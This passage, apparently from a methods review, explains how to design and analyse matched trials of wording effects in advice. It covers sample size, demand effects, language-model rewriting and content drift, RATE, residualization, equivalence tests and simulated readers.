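
For example, suppose a person first splits a portfolio 50/50/0 among three funds, is advised to hold 20/50/30, and ends with 40/40/20. The weight is 900/1,800, or 0.5. The person moved halfway toward the advice, but also took money out of the second fund, which the advice left unchanged. In the experiment, the average weight was 0.51 among people who revised and 0.41 across the whole sample.

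Weight on advice, unlike pass-through, can include movement that would have happened without the advice. Choi and colleagues therefore checked whether people also moved toward the recommendation they had not seen, and found that they did not once the analysis accounted for the one they had seen. This check partly makes up for the lack of a no-advice arm, because a general urge to rebalance would probably have moved people toward both recommendations.

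### Whether a rationale is only presentation

The rationales could themselves affect how participants judged the advice. The one for the aggressive portfolio cited high volatility or a tendency toward negative returns as the reason for leaving out Products 5, 6, 9 and 10. Participants could see those figures in the table, so in the loosest sense the rationale added no facts. But participants also learned from it which figures the adviser had relied on, and some of the reasoning was poor. Products 5 and 6 were less volatile than three of the products the AI recommended, including the one that received 30% of the money. A careful reader who noticed this could reasonably trust the advice less, while a quick reader might conclude that Products 5 and 6 were unusually volatile.

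The two rationales also differed in how they treated risk. The conservative one included a warning that Products 10 and 11 had very high risk ratings. The aggressive one described its portfolio as balanced and Product 11's returns in favorable terms, but omitted that product's risk grade. Adding a rationale was therefore a different treatment for each recommendation, and the result concerns these two paragraphs rather than explanations in general.

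A trial could test whether having an explanation matters regardless of its content by adding an arm with a paragraph of similar length that only restates the recommended percentages. Asking participants how risky they think each product is would then show whether the real rationale had taught them anything. Choi and colleagues asked participants how their own portfolios compared with the AI's, and 27% believed that theirs had both higher expected return and lower risk, which was true for only 3%. But they asked after the final decision, so participants who had rejected the advice may have convinced themselves of this only afterwards.

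### How many people a trial needs

Trials usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For two choice shares p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Shares to tell apart | Difference | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | about 385 |
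| 50% and 55% | 5 points | about 1,560 |

Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect quadruples the sample it needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. A four-arm trial designed to detect a difference of 5 percentage points needs more than 6,200 people. With 150 people per arm, the number Maier and colleagues recruited, a trial of a yes-or-no choice could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more.

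Testing whether presentation changes the effect of content takes even more participants. This interaction is a difference between two differences, and in a balanced crossed design its standard error is twice that of the main effect. In the pension experiment, the standard error was 0.033 for pass-through and about 0.066 for the rationale's effect on it. A trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as small as a given main effect. The experiment's 400 participants were plenty to show that content mattered, but too few to settle how the rationale affected pass-through.

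### How many stimulus pairs a trial needs

More people can't make up for too few texts. A *stimulus pair* is one item of advice in its two matched variants, and a trigger may work well in one pair and badly in another. If the true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of σ_pair, a trial with k pairs has a standard error of

√(σ_pair² / k + sampling error²)

where the sampling error comes from the limited number of people. With a standard deviation of 6 points and four pairs, the part due to pairs is 6/√4, or 3 points. It stays at 3 points even if a million people take part. A true average effect of 5 points would then be hard to distinguish from zero.

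The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for a two-arm trial in which each person makes one choice and people split roughly evenly between the options.

| Stimulus pairs | 3,120 people | 12,480 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

In a trial with 4 pairs and 3,120 people, quadrupling the number of people lowers the standard error by 0.4 points, while quadrupling the number of pairs lowers it by 1.2 points. Writing twelve more pairs is also likely to cost less than recruiting 9,000 more people. The extra uncertainty from using few pairs matters only if the claim is about the trigger in general. A bank that wants to know which of two fixed messages works better needs only one pair.

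Using several pairs also deals with a problem that *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) identifies in tests of language models. Any edit to a text changes some incidental wording along with the intended feature. When the patient's gender was swapped in 919 medical questions, a model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Simply paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the changes after the gender swap are not by themselves evidence of gender bias.

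People may be less sensitive to paraphrase than that model, and researchers can test this by including two neutral versions in the trial that differ only in incidental wording. Across many pairs, the effects of incidental wording should also vary in direction and largely cancel out, while a real trigger effect should keep the same direction.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

*Preregistration* means recording the plan publicly before collecting data. For a matched trial, the plan should specify the main comparison and outcome, the number of people and pairs, and the rules for excluding participants. Those rules shouldn't depend on anything that happens after participants read the advice. For example, if confident wording bores some people and they fail an attention check, excluding them leaves two groups that no longer resemble each other.

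Choi and colleagues preregistered their analysis plans, and one of their supplementary results shows why readers need to know which comparison is the main one. Among people who revised after the conservative recommendation, those who saw the rationale lowered their expected return by 0.5 percentage points more than those who didn't, and the difference was statistically significant. But this was one of six comparisons, and if all six were independent and the rationale had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26%. The analysis also left out people who hadn't revised, and the rationale could have influenced who revised. The result justifies another trial, but it isn't evidence that explanations make people cautious.

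Adjusting for each person's first answer can also make the estimate more precise without adding participants. In the pension experiment, this gave a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.037 for subtracting the first answer from the final one. Subtraction would need about a quarter more participants to reach the same precision.

### Participants who guess the hypothesis

Participants who work out what a trial is testing may change their answers to help the researcher. This *demand effect* could look just like an effect of wording. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) estimated its possible size by creating it deliberately. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, the researchers told some people that they expected higher responses than normal and others that they expected lower ones. These hints shifted behaviour by an average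 of 0.13 standard deviations across eleven standard tasks. When the researchers instead said that participants would be doing them a favour by responding that way, the average shift was 0.6 standard deviations.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less of a demand effect. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis in advance, which did not make the original effects larger. In one experiment, about attitudes to attacking a democracy, adding a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis increased the effect by 14 points among workers on the platform Mechanical Turk. The bonus had no detectable effect in samples from a survey company, where respondents seemed to pay less attention.

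*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis. The effect varied widely, and the range predicted for a new study ran from 0.89 standard deviations toward the hypothesis to 0.46 against it, so some participants apparently do the opposite of what they think researchers want.

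These shifts are small compared with the 50-point gap in the disease problem, but not compared with a 5-point effect. For a choice that splits evenly, 0.13 standard deviations is 6.5 percentage points. Mummolo and Peterson estimate that, at worst, demand inflates an effect by two to three points. The shifts should be smaller in a between-person matched trial than in the experiments with explicit hints, because participants see only one version and can't easily tell what varies. A conspicuous trigger, such as an app that ticks a box for the user, makes this easier to guess.

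De Quidt and colleagues' method can test whether demand explains a result. In the savings example, researchers could tell some people in the trigger-toward-A arm that they expect fewer people than usual to choose A, and some in the trigger-toward-B arm that they expect more. If 59% and 51% of these people then chose A, the gap would shrink from 14 points to 8. Demand no stronger than those hints could then explain only part of the effect.

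An easier way to check for a demand effect is to look at when it appears, though this needs enough data. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the instructions favourably described an AI that sometimes withholds advice, which could have encouraged people to accept the advice it did give. Such an effect should have appeared from the start. Before the AI first withheld advice, however, experts using it accepted advice only 3.9 percentage points more often than experts in the control group (p = 0.784). Those figures imply a margin of error of about 28 points either way, so the trial could have missed even a large demand effect.

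## Writing matched variants with language models, and how the content drifts

The sample-size calculations above assume that the researcher already has matched pairs. A trial with sixteen pairs needs thirty-two texts, and writing them by hand is slow, so a researcher may want to use a language model. But a model asked to change one feature of a text often introduces *content drift*, which is unintended change in facts, strength, emphasis or length. The amount of drift depends partly on how much freedom the model has.

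### Four ways to produce a pair

The most controlled method is a fixed template, a text in which only one phrase changes. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used templates in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* to write questions about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. GPT-5 proposed 288 scenarios, and the researchers kept and edited 240. Each question gave the chance of a good outcome either directly ("80% chance of success") or through its complement ("20% chance of not succeeding"). A program checked that the two percentages in every pair added up to 100, and two people checked that nothing else differed. The drawback is stiff wording, since few people would speak of a chance of "not succeeding". Templates also don't make it easier to write a neutral variant. The neutral version in this study still gave the chance of the good outcome, so Zhang and colleagues treated comparisons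 with it as secondary.

Word substitution starts from a natural text and swaps individual words, such as "will" for "may". The rest of the text stays the same, but it may no longer make sense with the new words. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to make negative film reviews positive. One reviewer had kindly given a film 2 points instead of 1 and called it "without a doubt the worst movie". The model changed "worst" to "best" and left the score unchanged. A contradiction like that in advice appears in only one of the two versions, and it gives people who notice it a good reason to distrust the adviser.

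A third method is to generate both versions from a fixed list of claims. For the savings advice, the list would contain the amount, the interest rate, the collection date and the right to stop. One instruction tells the model to express every claim on the list and add none, and another sets the tone. The results read more naturally than templates, and anyone can check them against the list. The model still chooses the order, emphasis and connecting words, and the tone instruction can also affect the claims themselves. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive, and describes their factual content as identical. But the hedged end uses words like "speculative", and the assertive end uses phrases like "mathematical fact". A reader who took those words seriously would form different beliefs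 about the evidence depending on the version.

In free rewriting, researchers give the model a finished text and ask it to change one thing. This produces the most natural prose but offers the least control. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, proposed having a model rephrase a social media post to express more anger without changing anything else. They acknowledge that a prompt may not isolate one aspect of language, and report finding no significant bias when they inspected the rewrites by hand. Inspection works well for confirming that the intended feature changed, but Reber and colleagues consider it less effective for finding unrequested changes.

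### What drift looks like

A model asked only to make savings advice sound more confident might make any of the changes below. The examples are invented.

| Type of drift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped caveat | It pays 4% for the first year. | It definitely pays 4%. |
| Added reason | I'd choose this account. | I'd definitely choose this account, because it's the safest. |
| Altered number | It pays 3.8%. | It pays a solid 4%. |
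| Stronger claim | Most savers earn more here. | Savers earn more here. |
| Greater length | You can stop whenever you like. | You are completely free to stop at any time, whenever you like. |
| Changed sentiment | The app is basic. | The app is refreshingly simple. |

A program can easily catch altered numbers by comparing the figures in the two versions. In a trial of confident wording, changes in the strength of a claim are much harder to catch because they resemble the change the researcher wanted. For example, if the original says "most savers earn more here", adding "I'm sure that" expresses more confidence in the same claim, but dropping "most" changes the claim.

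### How often content drifts

Most measurements of drift come from summaries and relayed messages, so they are better evidence of which features are fragile than of how often a careful rewrite fails.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. For the reviews, the rate was between 14.5% and 16% for three of the models and 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. Most changes were into or out of the neutral category, and the most common change among reviews was from positive to neutral. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries, depending on the model, changed from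 negative to positive. Some of the changes may be labelling errors, because a text on the border between two categories can get a different label without any real change in tone.

The figures differ between versions of the work. The published paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), covers five model families instead of three and reports a rate of 26.42%. A UC San Diego news article, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives 26.5%.

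The published paper also reports a study of purchases. According to UC San Diego, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original. The paper's abstract describes this as a 32% increase in the likelihood of buying, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

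That gap isn't typical of ordinary summaries, because the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive. Such changes are rare, if the rates in the first version are a guide. The study also doesn't show that sentiment alone caused the gap, because summaries leave things out. A participant who read one may never have learned about a fault that the original reviewer described.

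Prompting a model to avoid drift doesn't reliably prevent it. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, including a prompt that told the model not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment. UC San Diego reports that none of them worked in all cases and that some made the models less reliable in other respects.

Ghafouri and Ferrara measured which details disappear first. They passed a 195-word news article about library renovations along chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, in which each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts. By the end, the text had shrunk to about 50 words and kept an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 details. Hedges and claims had a half-life of one step, and percentages, quotations and durations had half-lives of one to three steps. The city's name survived in every chain.

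Confidence also drifted. The ten texts about sweeteners started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps they were all near 4.4. In a trial of tone, this sort of drift would shrink the difference the researcher wanted to study.

Telling a model to share the important parts encourages it to cut the rest, so a model told to preserve everything should lose less. Even so, the results suggest checking caveats and percentages before names and places. They also suggest that a text shouldn't be trusted just because it reads well, since people rated the texts that had gone through 100 steps as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

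### Asking the same question twice

A researcher can't avoid rewriting by asking a model the same question in two wordings and pairing the answers, because the wording can change the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues put their template questions to seven models, which could answer yes, no or uncertain. In 2,153 of 6,644 combinations of scenario, probability and model (32.41%), the recommendation changed when the question gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. The rate ranged from 21.58% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.33% for GPT-4o-mini.

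Only 42 cases were direct reversals between yes and no. In 1,301 cases, the model's answer changed from uncertain under the gain wording to no under the loss wording, and in another 681 it changed from yes to uncertain. The explanations changed as well. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers on a five-point scale without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They judged that the answers to loss-worded questions presented more risk (3.51 against 3.24) and were more directive (3.55 against 3.23). A study that used such a pair to test how framing affects readers would be comparing two different recommendations.

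A model's answers can differ even when the wording of the question stays the same. In a follow-up with three models and 32 of the scenarios, now phrased conversationally, two answers to the same question fell into different categories 7.12% of the time, compared with 34.32% for questions in different frames. Stating both probabilities in the question reduced the disagreement between frames to 6.68%, about the same as when the question was simply repeated. Telling the model to work out the complementary probability itself reduced it only to 22.83%. It is therefore safer to obtain one recommendation, from a question that states both probabilities, and then vary how the advice expresses it.

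### Rewriting twice

Suppose a researcher has one confident recommendation and asks a model for a hedged version. Only the hedged version has passed through the model, which may also have shortened it or tidied its grammar. To address this, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) has the model rewrite the hedged version back into a confident one. The researcher then compares the two rewrites and doesn't use the original.

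Reber and colleagues developed RATE for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Let y be the original text, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be its confident and hedged rewrites. R is the score that a text receives. In a trial with people, R would be the share of readers who accept the advice. For a confident original, an ordinary comparison calculates

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)),

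while RATE calculates

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Label each original as confident or hedged.
2. Have the model rewrite it in the opposite tone and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result back into the original tone.
4. Subtract the score of the hedged rewrite from the score of the confident rewrite.
5. Average these differences separately for texts that started out confident and texts that started out hedged, then combine the two averages in proportion to the number of texts.

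The separate averages are useful in themselves, because removing confidence from one text may not have the opposite effect of adding it to another.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o corrected the typos while changing the first word, which raised one review's score from −7.6 to −5.6. From that single rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE correctly found no effect. Across the whole dataset, the error from single rewrites grew with the number of typos added, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. For existing reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of response length than a simple comparison of long and short responses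 did, so long responses may score higher partly because of other differences between the texts.

Two assumptions guarantee that RATE's estimates are correct on average. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model must be as likely to fix typos when making a text hedged as when making it confident. The side effects must also add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. If typos hurt confident advice more than hedged advice, tone would have a different effect in the cleaned-up texts than in the originals.

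### A worked example

Suppose 60% of readers accept the confident original, confidence raises acceptance by 5 percentage points, and passing a text through the model lowers it by 3, perhaps because the result sounds generic.

| Text | Accept the advice | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Confident original | 60% | |
| Hedged rewrite | 52% | 60 − 5 for tone − 3 for rewriting |
| Confident text, rewritten twice | 57% | 60 − 3 for rewriting |

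The original and the hedged rewrite differ by 8 points, which overstates the effect of tone. The correct figure is 5 points, the difference between the two rewrites.

This works only if the second pass adds no further shift. That is plausible for typos, because a corrected typo stays corrected, but a text can get shorter with every pass. If the second pass lowers acceptance by another 2 points, acceptance of the twice-rewritten text falls to 55% and confidence appears to add only 3 points. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that details kept disappearing for about twenty steps, so it isn't safe to assume that the first pass causes the whole shift.

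The direction of the rewrite can also cause errors. A model making the advice more confident might drop the caveat that the interest rate lasts only a year, but it would be less likely to do so when making the advice more hedged. If confidence alone raises acceptance by 5 points and losing the caveat adds 4, the comparison shows a difference of 9 points. Rewriting twice can't fix this, because the caveat is missing from only one text.

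Errors that both rewrites share leave the comparison fair, but they can still harm readers. In the vowel test, the model changed a reviewer's "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then, when reversing the rewrite, to "My ex-girlfriend". This is harmless in a film review, but a similar error in advice about a drug dose would give both groups of readers wrong information.

The extra rewriting is cheap, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. Recruiting participants costs more. A trial would need about 4,200 people per arm to detect the 3-point loss from rewriting with 80% power, but a trial that tests only tone doesn't need to show anyone the original. Reber and colleagues tested RATE on models that score text, so it is unclear how well its assumptions hold for human readers.

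### Separating the feature from the rest of the text

RATE cancels side effects without identifying them. More recent methods try to separate the chosen feature from everything else in the text. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026), the user does this before any rewriting by deciding which parts of a text are fixed content and which are modifiable style. The method then searches for the stylistic feature with the largest effect and revises only the style. In the paper's main example, a university course description keeps its topic and prerequisites but may become more direct or more detailed. Content and style are harder to separate in advice, because an extra detail about a savings account can change what a reader believes about it.

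In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) instead accept that the texts will drift and correct for it in the analysis. A latent textual treatment is a feature, such as civility, that researchers have to measure from the text itself. To vary the feature, the team uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They strengthen one component by different amounts while the model writes, then measure how strongly the feature shows in each text. They count the top fifth of texts as treated and the bottom fifth as untreated. Strengthening a component rarely changes only the intended feature, so the more civil texts might also be longer.

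One way to handle this is to compare texts that differ only in the treatment. A researcher can convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and control for it statistically. But a good embedding also captures the treatment. When the treatment is civility, texts with the same embedding are equally civil, so no civil and uncivil texts remain to compare. *Residualization* removes the treatment from the embedding before the researcher uses it as a control.

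1. Predict each number in the embedding from whether the text is treated.
2. Subtract the prediction and keep the remainder, called the residual.
3. Estimate the effect of the treatment while controlling for the residuals.

As a shortcut, Feldman and colleagues also tried dropping the one direction along which the embeddings vary most. When the intervention on the model had worked well, that direction contained much of the information about the treatment.

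The method assumes that among texts with the same residuals, treated and untreated ones are both reasonably common and differ in their other features by at most a small distance, δ. It also assumes that each unit of that distance changes the average outcome by at most L. The estimated effect is then wrong by at most 2Lδ. For example, suppose hedged and confident texts with the same residuals differ in length by at most 10 words, and each word changes acceptance by at most 0.1 points. The error is then at most 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2 points, so if the estimated tone effect is 5 points, the true effect is between 3 and 7.

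The limit on δ is the hardest assumption to defend. If every hedged text is 20 words longer than its confident counterpart, tone predicts the difference in length perfectly, and the subtraction removes that difference from the controls. The analysis then attributes the effect of the extra words to tone. Residualization therefore can't correct for drift that always accompanies the bias trigger, which is the most serious kind in a matched trial.

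The existing tests don't address this weakness. Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts with three language models, but they simulated the outcomes from the residualized embeddings instead of asking people to respond. Any drift that the subtraction had removed therefore could not affect the results. Under these favorable conditions, residualization had much less bias than controlling for the full embeddings.

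Most trials of advice are also too small for this kind of adjustment. A trial with 36 pairs has 72 texts, while an embedding typically has hundreds of dimensions. It is more practical to generate both versions from the same list of claims and test the pairs before the trial.

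## Testing whether two variants are equivalent

Researchers can test whether two variants are equivalent by comparing the texts or by asking people what they believe after reading them. Comparing the texts takes little enough effort to do for every pair before a trial starts, and it can catch dropped caveats, altered numbers and other changes in content. But information equivalence concerns readers' beliefs, so a pair can pass every text comparison without being equivalent.

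### Comparing the texts

The most literal check splits each version into short claims and tests whether the other version *entails* each one, meaning that the claim must be true if the other version is true. The test has to run in both directions. Suppose a rewrite turns "the account pays 4% for the first year" into "the account pays 4%". The rewrite entails that the account pays 4% in the first year, so a researcher who only looks for the original's claims in the rewrite will find nothing missing. The reverse test fails, because the original doesn't entail that the account keeps paying 4% after the first year. A language model can run hundreds of these comparisons, but it may overlook the same changes as the model that wrote the texts, so a person should check a sample.

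An entailment test compares only literal content, so it can't detect information leakage. A pair also passes if one version opens with a warning and the other puts it at the end.

Readers can notice such changes in emphasis in a blind comparison. They see both versions without learning which feature the researcher meant to change, and mark anything that could affect the decision and appears in only one version. But because they compare the texts side by side, unlike participants, they may spot differences that no participant would notice and miss inferences that people draw only when they see one version alone.

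A similarity score replaces these readers with a program that converts each text into an embedding and measures how closely the two embeddings match, with 1 as the maximum. This works well for finding a rewrite that has wandered off topic, but poorly for finding a small change that matters. "You can stop whenever you like" and "you can't stop whenever you like" may well get a high score, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

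No particular score means "same information", so it helps to have a baseline. One option is a harmless paraphrase that changes about as much of the text as the edit under study, which Yang and colleagues used in tests of language models. They used this baseline to reanalyse a study of how patients' gender and writing style affect models' medical recommendations, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase did. A researcher could similarly check whether two variants differ more in wording, or in the beliefs they produce in readers, than a text and its harmless paraphrase do.

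### A worked example from financial advice

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) ran several of these checks on 24 pieces of financial advice. They also describe the experiment in a shorter paper, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026). Both papers report 1,140 ratings from 285 American participants with an average age of 39.76, and the longer paper cites the shorter one for the experiment. The two papers therefore report the same evidence, and neither replicates the other.

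The advice covered eight decisions, such as whether to buy travel insurance or what to do with a large holding in a single stock. Each decision had three versions of the advice, written in the style of an AI assistant (impersonal and analytical), a certified financial planner (measured and based on principles) and an online community (informal and based on experience). According to the longer paper, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote the AI-style texts, and the researchers wrote the others by hand. They kept the facts, numbers, recommendation and core reasoning the same across the three versions.

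| Check | Result | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 12 linguistic features | 10 differed between the styles | That the content stayed the same |
| Three annotators who had not been told the styles | Majorities found the facts, recommendation and core reasoning preserved in all eight scenarios, but extra information that might matter in five | What someone infers from one version alone |
| Embedding similarity | 0.73 to 0.84 between styles in the same scenario, about 0.3 between scenarios | That two texts on one topic give the same advice |
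| Comparison with 72 real texts | Similar on some features but not others | That the versions are equivalent |

The annotators were only partly blind, since they identified the intended style in 91.7% of their judgments. Any who expected planners to give fuller advice could have let that expectation affect the comparison. The annotators flagged extra information mostly in the community versions, typically in the anecdotes that belong to that style.

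The texts also differed in reading level, which was about grade 14 for the AI-style texts and about grade 8 for the community texts. Some participants may therefore have understood more of the community version, even if both contained the same facts.

Comparing the constructed texts with real ones tests how realistic they are. On a scale of how categorical or conversational the language is, the AI-style advice scored 27.36 and real AI advice scored 27.31. Formality matched less well, because the AI-style texts were the most formal of the three constructed styles, while real AI texts were the least formal of the three real sources. Kapadia and colleagues therefore describe the versions as controlled styles, not faithful copies of each source.

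Each participant rated four pieces of advice on ten seven-point scales. The advice was randomly assigned a correct source label, no label or a wrong one. Kapadia and colleagues found that planner-style advice scored better than AI-style advice on nine of the ten scales, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Trust was 0.24 points higher and willingness to follow the advice was 0.23 points higher. Community-style advice was easier to read than AI-style advice, but its source seemed less knowledgeable, and people trusted the two about equally. Without labels, planner-style advice still scored better than AI-style advice on eight scales.

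Participants also ranked all three versions of another piece of advice side by side. Kapadia and colleagues report that 47.4% put the planner style first, compared with 29.1% for the community style and 23.5% for the AI style. An "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable, but joint tests found no sign that the effect of style depended on the label. The shorter paper highlights two such interactions, but these are two significant results out of 40, which is what chance alone would produce on average.

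Most of the flagged additions were in the community versions, so the comparison between planner and AI styles is cleaner. Still, one of its outcomes looks like a failed belief check. Participants rated whether following the advice could put the person in the scenario at financial risk, and the rating was 0.33 points lower for planner-style advice than for AI-style advice, even though the recommendation, and therefore the risk of following it, was the same. A professional tone may be reassuring, or the planner's principles and trade-offs may have taught readers something. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations. They also can't show which part of the style mattered, because voice, tone, structure and the presentation of reasoning all changed together.

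### Asking readers what they believe

The simplest test is to ask readers comprehension questions, such as "When does the bank collect the money?" The text contains the answer, so the researcher can score the responses. If readers of one version do worse, the versions don't convey the same facts in practice, even if an entailment test finds them equivalent. But two groups can get every answer right and still disagree about something that isn't in the text, such as whether the bank is likely to raise its fees.

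A belief check covers these unstated matters. Dafoe and colleagues recommend *placebo tests*, which check for differences in beliefs that the wording should not have affected. A good placebo belief meets three conditions, which apply to advice as follows.

1. The wording could plausibly change it.
2. It could affect the choice.
3. The feature under study doesn't affect the thing itself.

In the savings example, readers of "$5 a day" might expect lower fees than readers of "$150 a month", perhaps because they associate small daily sums with cheap apps. Fees matter to the choice, and the bank sets them regardless of how the adviser phrases the amount, so the belief meets all three conditions. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for things that occur together in real life, since readers tend to infer one from the other. In their experiment on democracies, they asked what the country had been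 like ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat its features as effects of its present government.

As in the democracy experiment, added detail only partly equalized beliefs when Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. The name also changed beliefs about the applicant's background. Including an assessment of how good a worker she was narrowed many of these differences, but the name still affected beliefs about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. For the savings advice, stating the fees would probably equalize beliefs about fees, but perhaps not about customer service.

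Extra detail can even widen a gap between variants. Calling a country a democracy should change readers' beliefs about its religion more if the scenario also places it in the Middle East, because democracy and religion are more closely related there than in the world as a whole. Long lists of details also tire readers and can make the case implausible.

Making the event look accidental, as the assassination story did, also worked in an experiment about a dispute between China and the United States. In one design, some respondents read that China had shot down an American plane, while others read only about the dispute. The two groups formed different beliefs about China's hostile intent. In another design, a Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one, and respondents read either that the planes collided or that they narrowly missed each other. These two groups held similar beliefs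 about China's intent.

The timing of the questions also matters. Asking about fees before the choice may make people consider fees they would otherwise have ignored, while asking afterwards may lead them to give answers that justify their choice. Dafoe and colleagues randomized the order of their questions and detected no relevant order effects. Still, it is safer to recruit a separate group who read the advice and answer only the belief questions, because their answers can't affect anyone's choice.

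### Simulated readers

Researchers can simulate these readers at very little cost by giving a language model a description of a person and one version of the text, then asking how that person would respond. Simulated readers are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, cite a comparison across 70 American studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones (r = 0.85) but were systematically too large.

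In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had three models rate the accuracy of political headlines with or without an AI's credibility label, as 522 people had done. After allowing for political affiliation, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 and 16.8% for the small Llama 3.2 model. All three models reproduced the direction of the effect, but a researcher using only Llama would have overestimated its size more than fiftyfold by this measure.

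LLMs that simulate people's answers realistically can still estimate treatment effects poorly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three LLMs simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on messages about climate change. The LLMs' errors in predicting individual answers were only 1.07 times as large as those of two simple statistical models, but their errors in estimating the effects of the messages were 2.10 times as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

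Li and Ji also showed the models examples of similar respondents. This made individual answers more realistic, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, the error in Claude 3 Haiku's estimates rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

In another test, they edited three of the messages by paraphrasing them, removing their persuasive content, or reversing it. The simulated effects on beliefs and policy support generally depended on the content, and fell most when the message argued the opposite. The simulated effects on action followed no consistent pattern. So if simulated readers make the same choices after reading two versions of some advice, that is weak evidence that real readers would too.

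Gui and Toubia found that simulations can go wrong because changing one detail also changes the model's assumptions about others. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied the price of a product. Raising the price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time, what rival products cost and how long the product had before it expired. Simulated demand rose with price before falling, whereas demand in a survey of about 1,000 people fell steadily. Describing the experimental design to the models consistently improved the simulations.

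Because simulated readers fill in unstated facts, they can at least help researchers decide what to ask real people. If a model infers lower fees after reading "$5 a day", researchers can ask whether people do too. Newer models may estimate effects better than most of those in these studies, but researchers would still have to check the estimates against human results.

### Showing that a difference is small

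Suppose a researcher asks two groups of readers how likely the account is to keep its 4% rate for another year, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answers differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the beliefs match, because a small or noisy study can miss a large difference. An ordinary placebo test therefore gets easier to pass as the sample gets smaller.

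An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the researcher who claims that the versions match. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. In this example, the interval is

1.5 ± 1.645 × 2, or −1.8 to 4.8.

The 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin of 5 points in either direction, but not within a margin of 3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether the difference is below the upper margin, and the other tests whether it is above the lower margin.

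| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test at 5% | Margin of 5 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | −8.4 to 11.4 | Not significant | Fails | Fails |
| 1.5 | 2 | −1.8 to 4.8 | Not significant | Passes | Fails |
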